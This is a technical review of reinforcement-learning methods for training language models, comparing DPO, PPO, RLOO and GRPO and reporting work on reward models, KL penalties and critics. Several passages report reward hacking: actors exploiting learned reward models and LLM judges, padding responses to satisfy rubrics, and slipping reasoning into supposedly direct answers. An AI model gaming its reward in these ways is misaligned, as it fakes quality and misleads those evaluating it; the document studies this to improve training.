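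Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did 57% of the time. People who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of cases. The evidence on dialogue was weaker because the researchers used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. They could not get a public PPO-trained model to outperform a 2.8-billion-parameter base model.

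PPO's weak results may have come from poor settings. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on programming problems from the APPS dataset. The SFT model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with batches of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the actor raised it to 44.4%.

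With these improvements, PPO did better than DPO on most measures. The table also includes iterative DPO, which trains the model on labeled pairs of its own new responses. The first three rows show results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the last two for Code Llama with 34 billion.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
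| Safety dialogue, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety dialogue, relative helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, harder programming problems | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was much larger on CodeContests, where the DPO model wrote a lot of meaningless code. For programming, neither method used a reward model. Test cases determined PPO's rewards and which programs counted as correct for DPO, so the programming results show the value of learning from fresh attempts, not the value of a learned reward. The study may also favor PPO, since one of its aims was to find better settings for PPO.

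Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on the same five preference datasets and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and 0.7 on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness.

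Changing the dataset affected the average score more than switching from DPO to PPO. The SFT model averaged 56.8. DPO reached 56.7 with comparisons from Stack Exchange and 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written responses and ratings. PPO reached 62.2 with UltraFeedback. For a team that mainly wants a better general chatbot, PPO's gain of about a point over DPO may not justify running two more networks and generating responses throughout training.

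### What a separate reward model adds

A separate reward model can score responses that no person has compared, including those the actor generates during training. DPO learns only from the preference pairs it is given, and the responses in those pairs often come from another model.

This mismatch had a large effect in Xu and colleagues' safety experiments. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the preference dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8% and made the responses much more helpful. Removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but the responses lost most of their helpfulness. PPO's responses were both safe and helpful without this filtering.

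Iterative DPO reduces the mismatch by using new responses. On general dialogue it closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO. But it used a learned reward model to label those responses, so it lost part of DPO's simplicity.

A reward model also allows training on prompts that have no collected comparisons. Ivison and colleagues used PPO on grade-school mathematics prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and accuracy on new problems of that kind rose from 46% to 62%. But the reward model has to be good enough for the new prompts. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, PPO gave worse results when it used mathematics prompts than when it used the general prompts the reward model had learned from. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 actor, mixing in extra mathematics and coding prompts lowered the overall average from 65.8 to 58.9, even with the larger reward model.

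### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but the actor can still exploit errors in a learned reward because DPO learns one implicitly. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference model generates the first two half the time each and never generates the third. The only comparison in the data favors the first over the second. An actor that generates the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the first two.

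The optimal actor under PPO's objective cannot produce a response that has zero probability under the reference, because its formula multiplies the reference's probability by a finite number. PPO also applies the KL penalty to the text the actor generates, so drifting toward text that is unlikely under the reference lowers the actor's reward. DPO compares the actor with the reference only on the responses in its dataset. In a small simulation with eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of a response outside its dataset from 11% to 23%.

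Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which put the same log-ratios into different loss functions. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat human-written ones.

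As the KL divergence from the reference grew, the win rate rose and then fell, as it had for the actors Gao and colleagues trained with PPO. Their formula for overoptimization also fit these results well. With weak constraints, most of the largest models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization. Its loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards, whereas DPO's loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as the gap grows.

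The usual training statistics were of little use in predicting the decline in quality. For DPO, the accuracy of the implicit reward in predicting preferences had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries. The log-probability of preferred responses fell during training, as in the second outcome in the table above, but quality improved at first as it fell and declined only later, so the fall was not in itself a bad sign. Penalizing length did not solve the problem, so the models must have been exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

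### Rewards that a program can check

When the reward is verifiable, a program replaces the reward model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program extracts the actor's answer and compares it with the known one. For a coding task, it runs the actor's code on test cases.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained models on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, using a rule-based reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The actors soon learned to follow the requested format, even though they got no reward for doing so. In early experiments, the researchers found that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could allow reward hacking.

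Even a simple rule takes some preparation. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changed problems so that every answer was an integer, because programs misread complicated formulas. If the original answer was (3 + √5)/2, the new problem could ask for the sum of 3, 5 and 2, which is 10. The paper also reports that penalizing responses for running past the length limit confused training, since their reasoning might have been sound. Ignoring those responses raised the score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

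An actor can also exploit a gap in a reward rule. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes models that learn when to reason at length and when to answer directly. With a simple reward function, their supposedly direct answers grew much longer during training and often contained the reasoning they were meant to omit.

### Tasks without a reliable check

Many tasks have no answer that a program can look up. Hu and colleagues left out proofs because their rule could not check them reliably. Programs can check proofs written in a formal language, but not whether an explanation is clear, a story is moving or advice suits the person who asked. Training for such tasks still relies on learned reward models or on language models used as judges, sometimes with a checklist.

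A rubric divides a vague judgment into smaller ones, but actors can exploit it too. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes training in which the reward was the share of rubric items a response satisfied. Reasoning and answers became much longer, and the researchers suspected reward hacking. But adding a length penalty reduced accuracy from 24.6% to 20.9%, so at least some of the extra reasoning was useful. Adding a reward for satisfying the whole rubric did not help, possibly because the actor earned it too rarely to learn from it.

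*Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) scores the actor's reasoning against a checklist and also checks its final answer. In the full version, the actor gets credit for its reasoning only if the answer is right. Without that condition, it earned high checklist scores by writing long responses, while its answers remained poor. The condition requires an answer that can be checked, so it does not extend to tasks such as writing a poem or a letter of condolence.

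### Reasoning systems that dropped the reference

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *DAPO* also dropped the KL penalty, so they didn't need a reference model. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used PPO with a critic, so it needed only two of the usual four models, the actor and the critic. *DAPO* was based on GRPO, which has no critic, so it needed only the actor.

*DAPO* removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It argues that RLHF aims to change a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started, but that a model learning to reason at length may have to move a long way, so the penalty is unnecessary. Training without it raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024. The paper measures the effects of several other changes one by one, but not the effect of removing the penalty, so the result shows only that training can succeed without it.

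Hu and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with a KL penalty in the reward, one with it in the loss, and one with neither. The version with neither had the best average across two mathematics benchmarks and one of graduate-level science questions, and its responses grew longer. In a separate test, a Llama 3.1 model also did better without a KL penalty in the loss. They reported that the penalty slowed training, used computation and added settings to tune. Saving memory is a weaker reason to drop the penalty, because a frozen reference model needs far less memory than a model in training.

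If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the formula for the best actor multiplies the reference's odds of being correct by e^(1/β). If the reference solves a problem 10% of the time, the best actor solves it 23% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 0.3 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore hardly limits the accuracy that perfect training could reach. If it still hurts in practice, that is probably because it slows learning.

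Hu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a reference model, which might be expected to weaken its other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 83.3% before training to 84.9% after. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, so it would not reveal whether the model had become worse at writing.

*UloRL* (2025) followed *DAPO* in removing the KL term when training models to write very long reasoning. The objective in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) also omits the KL term.

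### Reasons to keep a reference

A reference model can still be useful when the reward is reliable. Shah and colleagues ran asynchronous experiments, in which the actor learned from responses by older snapshots of itself, on mathematics and Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. A KL coefficient of just 0.005 stabilized training that was otherwise unstable.

Hu and colleagues had avoided this problem by updating the actor only once on each batch, so it always learned from its own latest responses. *DAPO* made 16 updates per batch and relied on clipping to control them. Whether a run needs a reference model may therefore depend on how old its data are, as well as on its reward.

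A reference model can also help preserve variety. Reinforcement learning can make an actor repeat a few successful solutions and abandon others, which matters if users draw several responses and keep the best. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes keeping a reference but measuring the actor's distance from it differently. One option is to swap the two models in the KL divergence, so that the average runs over the reference's responses. This penalizes lost variety much more strongly. For example, if the reference picks each of two tokens half the time and the actor always picks the first, the usual divergence is only 0.69 nats, but the swapped one is infinite because the actor never picks the second.

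The success of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *DAPO* without a reference model is weak evidence about training with a learned reward. The reference was introduced to limit the actor's exploitation of the reward model, and their actors had no reward model to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments are more informative because they used the same models with two kinds of reward. The KL penalty did not help when a fixed rule supplied the reward, but it prevented a collapse when a language model supplied it.

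A KL penalty does not always prevent such exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested it on tasks without a checkable answer. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first, and used a much larger model to measure true quality. The actors exploited the judge in similar ways with no penalty and with each of four KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1.

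## Training without a critic, and the critic's return, 2024 to 2026

A full-size critic takes as much memory as the actor, so researchers had a strong reason to look for a replacement. Two papers from February 2024 proposed using the scores of other responses to the same prompt instead of a critic. Most open-source projects have trained reasoning models this way since 2025. Later studies found that the abandoned critics had often predicted badly, and several teams have since built better ones.

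### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied an estimator called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to RLHF. The actor writes k responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

advantage of response i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 4, 3, 1 and 0. For the best response, the baseline is the average of the other three scores, 1.33, so its advantage is 4 − 1.33 = 2.67. Each response's baseline excludes its own score, which, as Lambert notes, keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

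*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It keeps PPO's clipping but computes the advantage from the mean and standard deviation of the whole group:

advantage of response i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

The four scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.58.

| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
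|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | +2.67 | +1.26 |
| 3 | 1.67 | +1.33 | +0.63 |
| 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −0.63 |
| 0 | 2.67 | −2.67 | −1.26 |

GRPO includes each response in its own baseline, although the usual rule is that a baseline must not depend on the action drawn. This is harmless because it changes only the average gradient's length, not its direction. Wei and colleagues show that subtracting the mean of a group of G responses gives, on average, the true gradient multiplied by 1 − 1/G, so with four responses the gradient is three-quarters as long.

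Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it can enlarge small differences between scores. Normalizing advantages over a whole batch can do this too, but GRPO does it separately for each prompt. Scores of 2.04, 2.03, 2.01 and 2.00 would get the same GRPO advantages as those in the table, so a prompt whose four responses score almost the same has as much weight as one whose scores differ clearly. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

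With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the advantages depend on how many responses are correct. If one of four is correct, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If two are correct, the correct responses get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the actor learns nothing from that prompt.

Comparing responses to the same prompt suits learned reward models partly because subtracting the group's average score removes arbitrary differences in score level between prompts, which a critic has to learn.

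The main drawback of removing the critic is that tokens no longer get individual credit. RLOO and basic GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, PPO's critic gave "Canberra" more credit than "It's", but these methods would give both the same credit. As with REINFORCE, a mistake in the last line of a solution also counts against the correct steps before it, and this averages out only over many responses.

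*DeepSeekMath* gives another reason for dropping the critic besides saving memory. The reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The project trained its model with GRPO, sampling 64 responses to each question and scoring them with a learned reward model. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. This shows that GRPO can improve a model, but not how much a critic would have added.

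### RLOO and PPO on human preferences

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO on two human-preference datasets, one of Reddit post summaries and one of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They used Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's response to the one in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
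|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient, critic as baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The third and fourth rows show the critic's effect most clearly. The policy gradient method used a critic, a large trained network, as its baseline, with λ = 1 and no clipping. REINFORCE used only a running average of past rewards, and it did slightly better in all three columns.

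PPO did even worse, and the critic seems to be part of the reason. In a separate test with Llama, the researchers ran PPO with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell each time they lowered λ, which gives the critic's predictions more weight relative to observed rewards. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference.

The size of PPO's deficit is less convincing. With Llama, PPO's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. PPO also scored 30 points below DPO in the same comparison, whereas Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO usually beats DPO. RLOO also took more time to sample, because it needs several responses per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones or study overoptimization.

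"Back to Basics" argues that RLHF can tolerate noisy gradients. The earlier failures that gave REINFORCE a poor reputation in language tasks involved networks that started from random or weak weights. A pretrained and fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so large, destructive updates are unlikely. In the paper's experiments, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average. If noise does little harm, there is no reason to accept a critic's errors to reduce it.

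The results also fit the explanation that the critics were bad. If so, a better critic might help, whereas it would not help much if noise is harmless.

### How well critics predict

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested critics against a more direct way of estimating the expected return. The language model continues a partial response several times, and the average reward of those continuations is an unbiased estimate of the value at that point. This is possible because a language model can resume from any partial response, whereas a robot that has fallen over cannot easily go back to the moment before it slipped.

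Suppose the actor finishes a half-written solution eight times and gets the right answer twice, so the estimated value is 0.25. After the next step, seven of eight continuations are right, and the estimate rises to 0.875. The step's advantage is the difference, +0.625, which VinePPO assigns to every token in the step. VinePPO uses the extra continuations only to estimate values and does not train the actor on them.

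By this standard, critics did poorly on mathematics problems. Their predictions were biased, and they ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. Most steps hardly changed the actor's chance of success, so a critic has to identify the few that did.

The researchers then replaced the critic's predictions with these estimates and kept PPO's other settings, which they had tuned extensively. With models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Each round took longer because of the extra sampling, but VinePPO reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Better credit for individual steps therefore improved training, at least in mathematics, which supports the view that estimating the value of each step is a sound idea that the critics carried out poorly.

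### Pretraining the critic and separating the lambdas

Long reasoning caused a more serious failure. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) studied PPO runs in which the actor stopped producing long chains of thought (CoT), or written-out reasoning. It traced the collapse to two faults in the critic and proposed a corrected version of PPO called VC-PPO.

The first fault is that the actor immediately starts learning from a new critic's poor predictions. VC-PPO therefore freezes the actor while pretraining the critic, as in the short warm-ups described earlier.

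The second fault is that the final reward has little influence on the early tokens of a long response. GAE multiplies the reward's weight by λ for every token between the reward and the token being evaluated. At λ = 0.95, the weight is about 0.6 for a token 10 places from the end, 0.006 at 100 places and 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000 places. Near the start of a long response, the critic's target therefore consists almost entirely of its own earlier predictions.

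VC-PPO uses separate values of λ for the actor and the critic. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its target at every token is the full observed return. The actor can keep a lower λ, which makes its advantages less noisy. VC-PPO did much better than ordinary PPO on AIME competition problems, Codeforces programming problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its results got worse when either repair was removed.

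VAPO, another method from 2025, also pretrains the critic and adapts the actor's λ to the length H of the response. Wei and colleagues give the formula as

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

where α is a constant. At α = 0.5, λ is 0.998 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. In both cases the final reward keeps a weight of about 14% at the first token. A larger α makes the actor rely less on the critic.

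These repairs prevent the collapse, but they do not clearly make a critic worth the extra memory and computation. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different methods. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 50.4% with VC-PPO, 50.2% with GRPO and 49.9% with RLOO. VC-PPO learned faster at first, but its lead shrank to almost nothing.

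### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues described a fault in the critic, which they call value flattening, that remains even after a warm-up and with λ = 1. They estimated the true values at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using at least 128 continuations per point. The actor's chance of success often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat.

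One cause is hidden in the critic's loss. With a single reward R at the end, no KL penalty and λ = 1, every token in a response has the same target, R. Let v_t be the critic's prediction at token t, and v̄ the average of its predictions over all T tokens. Each error can be split in two:

v_t − R = (v_t − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the response gives three terms. The cross term, 2(v_t − v̄)(v̄ − R), averages to zero because the deviations from an average always add up to zero. This leaves

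(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The first term on the right measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes the critic for changing its prediction partway through.

Suppose a response is correct, so R is 1, and the critic predicts 0.2 early on, 0.5 in the middle and 0.8 near the end. The loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. A critic that predicted 0.5 at all three points would have a loss of 0.25, even if the chance of success really rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

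With unlimited training responses, a critic would minimize squared error by predicting the true chance of success at each point, because some responses that reach an early point go on to fail. But a critic learns from a limited number of responses, and within each one the loss is lowest when it predicts the same value at every point.

The second cause is that two partial responses differing by one token are almost the same training example. Their gradients are similar, so training on every token repeats nearly the same update many times and pulls neighboring predictions together.

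Li and colleagues address the problem by training the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. They add a fourth point at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the actor's training does not change. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen3 models.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
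|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic trained at every token | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| PPO, critic trained at three or four points | 45.6% | 50.5% |

The gain over ordinary PPO was 8 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. The critic's errors also fell by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the response.

The spacing of the points and their coverage of the end of the response evidently matter too, so the variance penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Three randomly placed points would reduce the number of penalized predictions just as much, but they reached only 36.6% with the smaller model, slightly below ordinary PPO. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy was 44.1%, and the rate of repetitive text rose from 1% to 18%. With 16 or 64 points, most of the benefit disappeared.

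### Batch size and the value of a critic

Comparisons of PPO and GRPO have so far given conflicting results about which is better, and most used a single batch size. Wei and colleagues' *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, from November 2026, shows that batch size matters a great deal. They trained more than 1,200 actors, 96 of them language models, and varied the batch size, the task and how much the actor relied on the critic. PPO and GRPO used the same actor objective but calculated advantages differently.

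The PPO runs used the recent fixes: a pretrained critic, separate λ values for the actor and critic, and VAPO's length-based λ. The critic also had access to information hidden from the actor, such as the reference answer. This does not bias the gradient, because that information does not depend on which token the actor picks. GRPO usually sampled 16 responses per prompt, while PPO sampled one. Batch size here means the number of responses used for each actor update.

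A 3-billion-parameter language model solved mathematics problems in up to 4,096 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter language model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks in a computer terminal over up to 64 turns. The table shows average test scores.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
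| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperformed GRPO at small batch sizes, by up to 2.7 points on mathematics and 5.9 on terminal tasks. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO tied with the versions of PPO that relied lightly on the critic and beat the one that relied on it heavily (α = 0.1).

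Wei and colleagues explain this with two properties of a gradient estimate. Its alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way. Its noise scale, ν, is the variance of the estimate for a single response, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one is approximately

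c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch shrinks ν/B, but it cannot raise the result above c, and a critic's errors lower c.

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400. These made-up numbers give the following cosines:

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

GRPO's gradient becomes better than PPO's once the batch exceeds about 430 responses. Relying less on the critic improves PPO's gradient alignment, so GRPO then needs a larger batch to surpass PPO and may only match it.

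The researchers tested this account on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003. PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 in episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 in episodes of 200.

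The critic is therefore more useful in longer tasks. In the simpler task, swinging up a pendulum, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on the critic at a batch size of 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO that relied lightly on the critic was still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size tested. Using the critic only as a baseline, with λ = 1, worked almost exactly as well as setting α = 1.5. The critic was therefore useful mostly as a baseline, as in some of the 2015 robot experiments.

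Which method uses less computing also depends on scale. In the terminal, PPO with a batch of 128 and α = 0.5 scored about the same as GRPO with a batch of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes pretraining the critic, which took about 50 GPU-hours and served all the PPO runs. A team making only one PPO run would therefore use about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. At the largest batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing.

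A more accurate critic did not necessarily produce a better actor. On mathematics problems, a critic given the reference answer explained 97% of the variance in returns at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic without it. Yet the validation accuracy of the actors trained with these critics never differed by more than 0.9 points. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, so the reference answer helped mainly near the end, when the actor had few choices left to make.

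The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and each type of language task used only one starting model. Only the control tasks include measurements of alignment and noise during training, so the explanation is less certain for language models, although their scores follow the same pattern.

Some recent systems use a critic because sampling a group of attempts for each task would take too much computing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter agent on terminal tasks that could take more than 300 turns. One batch used hundreds of hours of computing in isolated test environments. They sampled one attempt per task, so there was no group to compare it with and the critic supplied the only baseline. PPO raised the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. They had no matching run without a critic, so the result shows that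 a critic can work at this scale, but not that it was the best choice.

### Critics that reason or classify

Other researchers have changed what the critic outputs. Shan and colleagues argue that predicting the outcome of a half-finished proof or calculation can take several steps of reasoning, and that a conventional critic cannot do them because it produces its number in one pass. In their tests, conventional critics with 14 billion parameters were hardly more accurate than ones with 0.6 billion.

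The generative critic writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its input also includes the actor's size and recent success rate, because it must predict how that particular actor will do. Average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with this critic, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO. Each training round took about 2.1 times as much computation as in standard PPO.

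*Start Classifying* (2026) makes a smaller change by using a categorical critic. It divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and trains the critic to give a probability for each. The target is a small bell curve around the observed return, so nearby bins also get some probability. The probability-weighted average of the bins is the critic's prediction, and the actor's update stays the same. On five sets of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 18.7% accuracy with this critic, compared with 15.9% with a conventional one.

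### From verifiable rewards to human preferences

Almost all the evidence for repairing or keeping the critic comes from tasks with verifiable rewards. The main comparison on human preferences, by Ahmadian and colleagues, favored dropping the critic, but their PPO runs came before these repairs and may have been poorly tuned. It is therefore unknown whether a pretrained critic, or one trained at a few points per response, would beat RLOO when rewards come from a learned reward model.

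Chat responses are usually much shorter than reasoning or terminal sessions, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a critic matters less for shorter tasks. However, InstructGPT used 64 responses per update, and at that batch size PPO still led GRPO by about a point in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs.

The KL penalty, which many recent experiments left out, also changes the critic's task. With a penalty at each token, the returns the critic is trained to predict vary within a response instead of being identical. The final score may still dominate these returns, and value flattening would then remain, but Li and colleagues tested only runs without a penalty.

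GRPO's division by the standard deviation could cause more trouble with a learned reward than with a reward of 1 or 0. When rewards are 1 or 0, a group of up to 16 responses with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, which limits how much the division can enlarge small differences, but reward-model scores have no such minimum. Wei and colleagues saw the effect in the pendulum task, where rewards were also continuous. With episodes of 25 actions, some groups' rewards came to vary hundreds of times more than others', and GRPO with the division did worse than GRPO without it.

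The largest unknown is how a critic affects reward hacking. A critic that identifies which tokens raised the score would also identify a phrase that the reward model wrongly rewarded, and the actor might learn to exploit it sooner. Alternatively, a critic could make training more efficient without changing how far the actor can safely be optimized. Testing this would require runs with and without a repaired critic against the same learned reward model, with people judging the responses throughout training.
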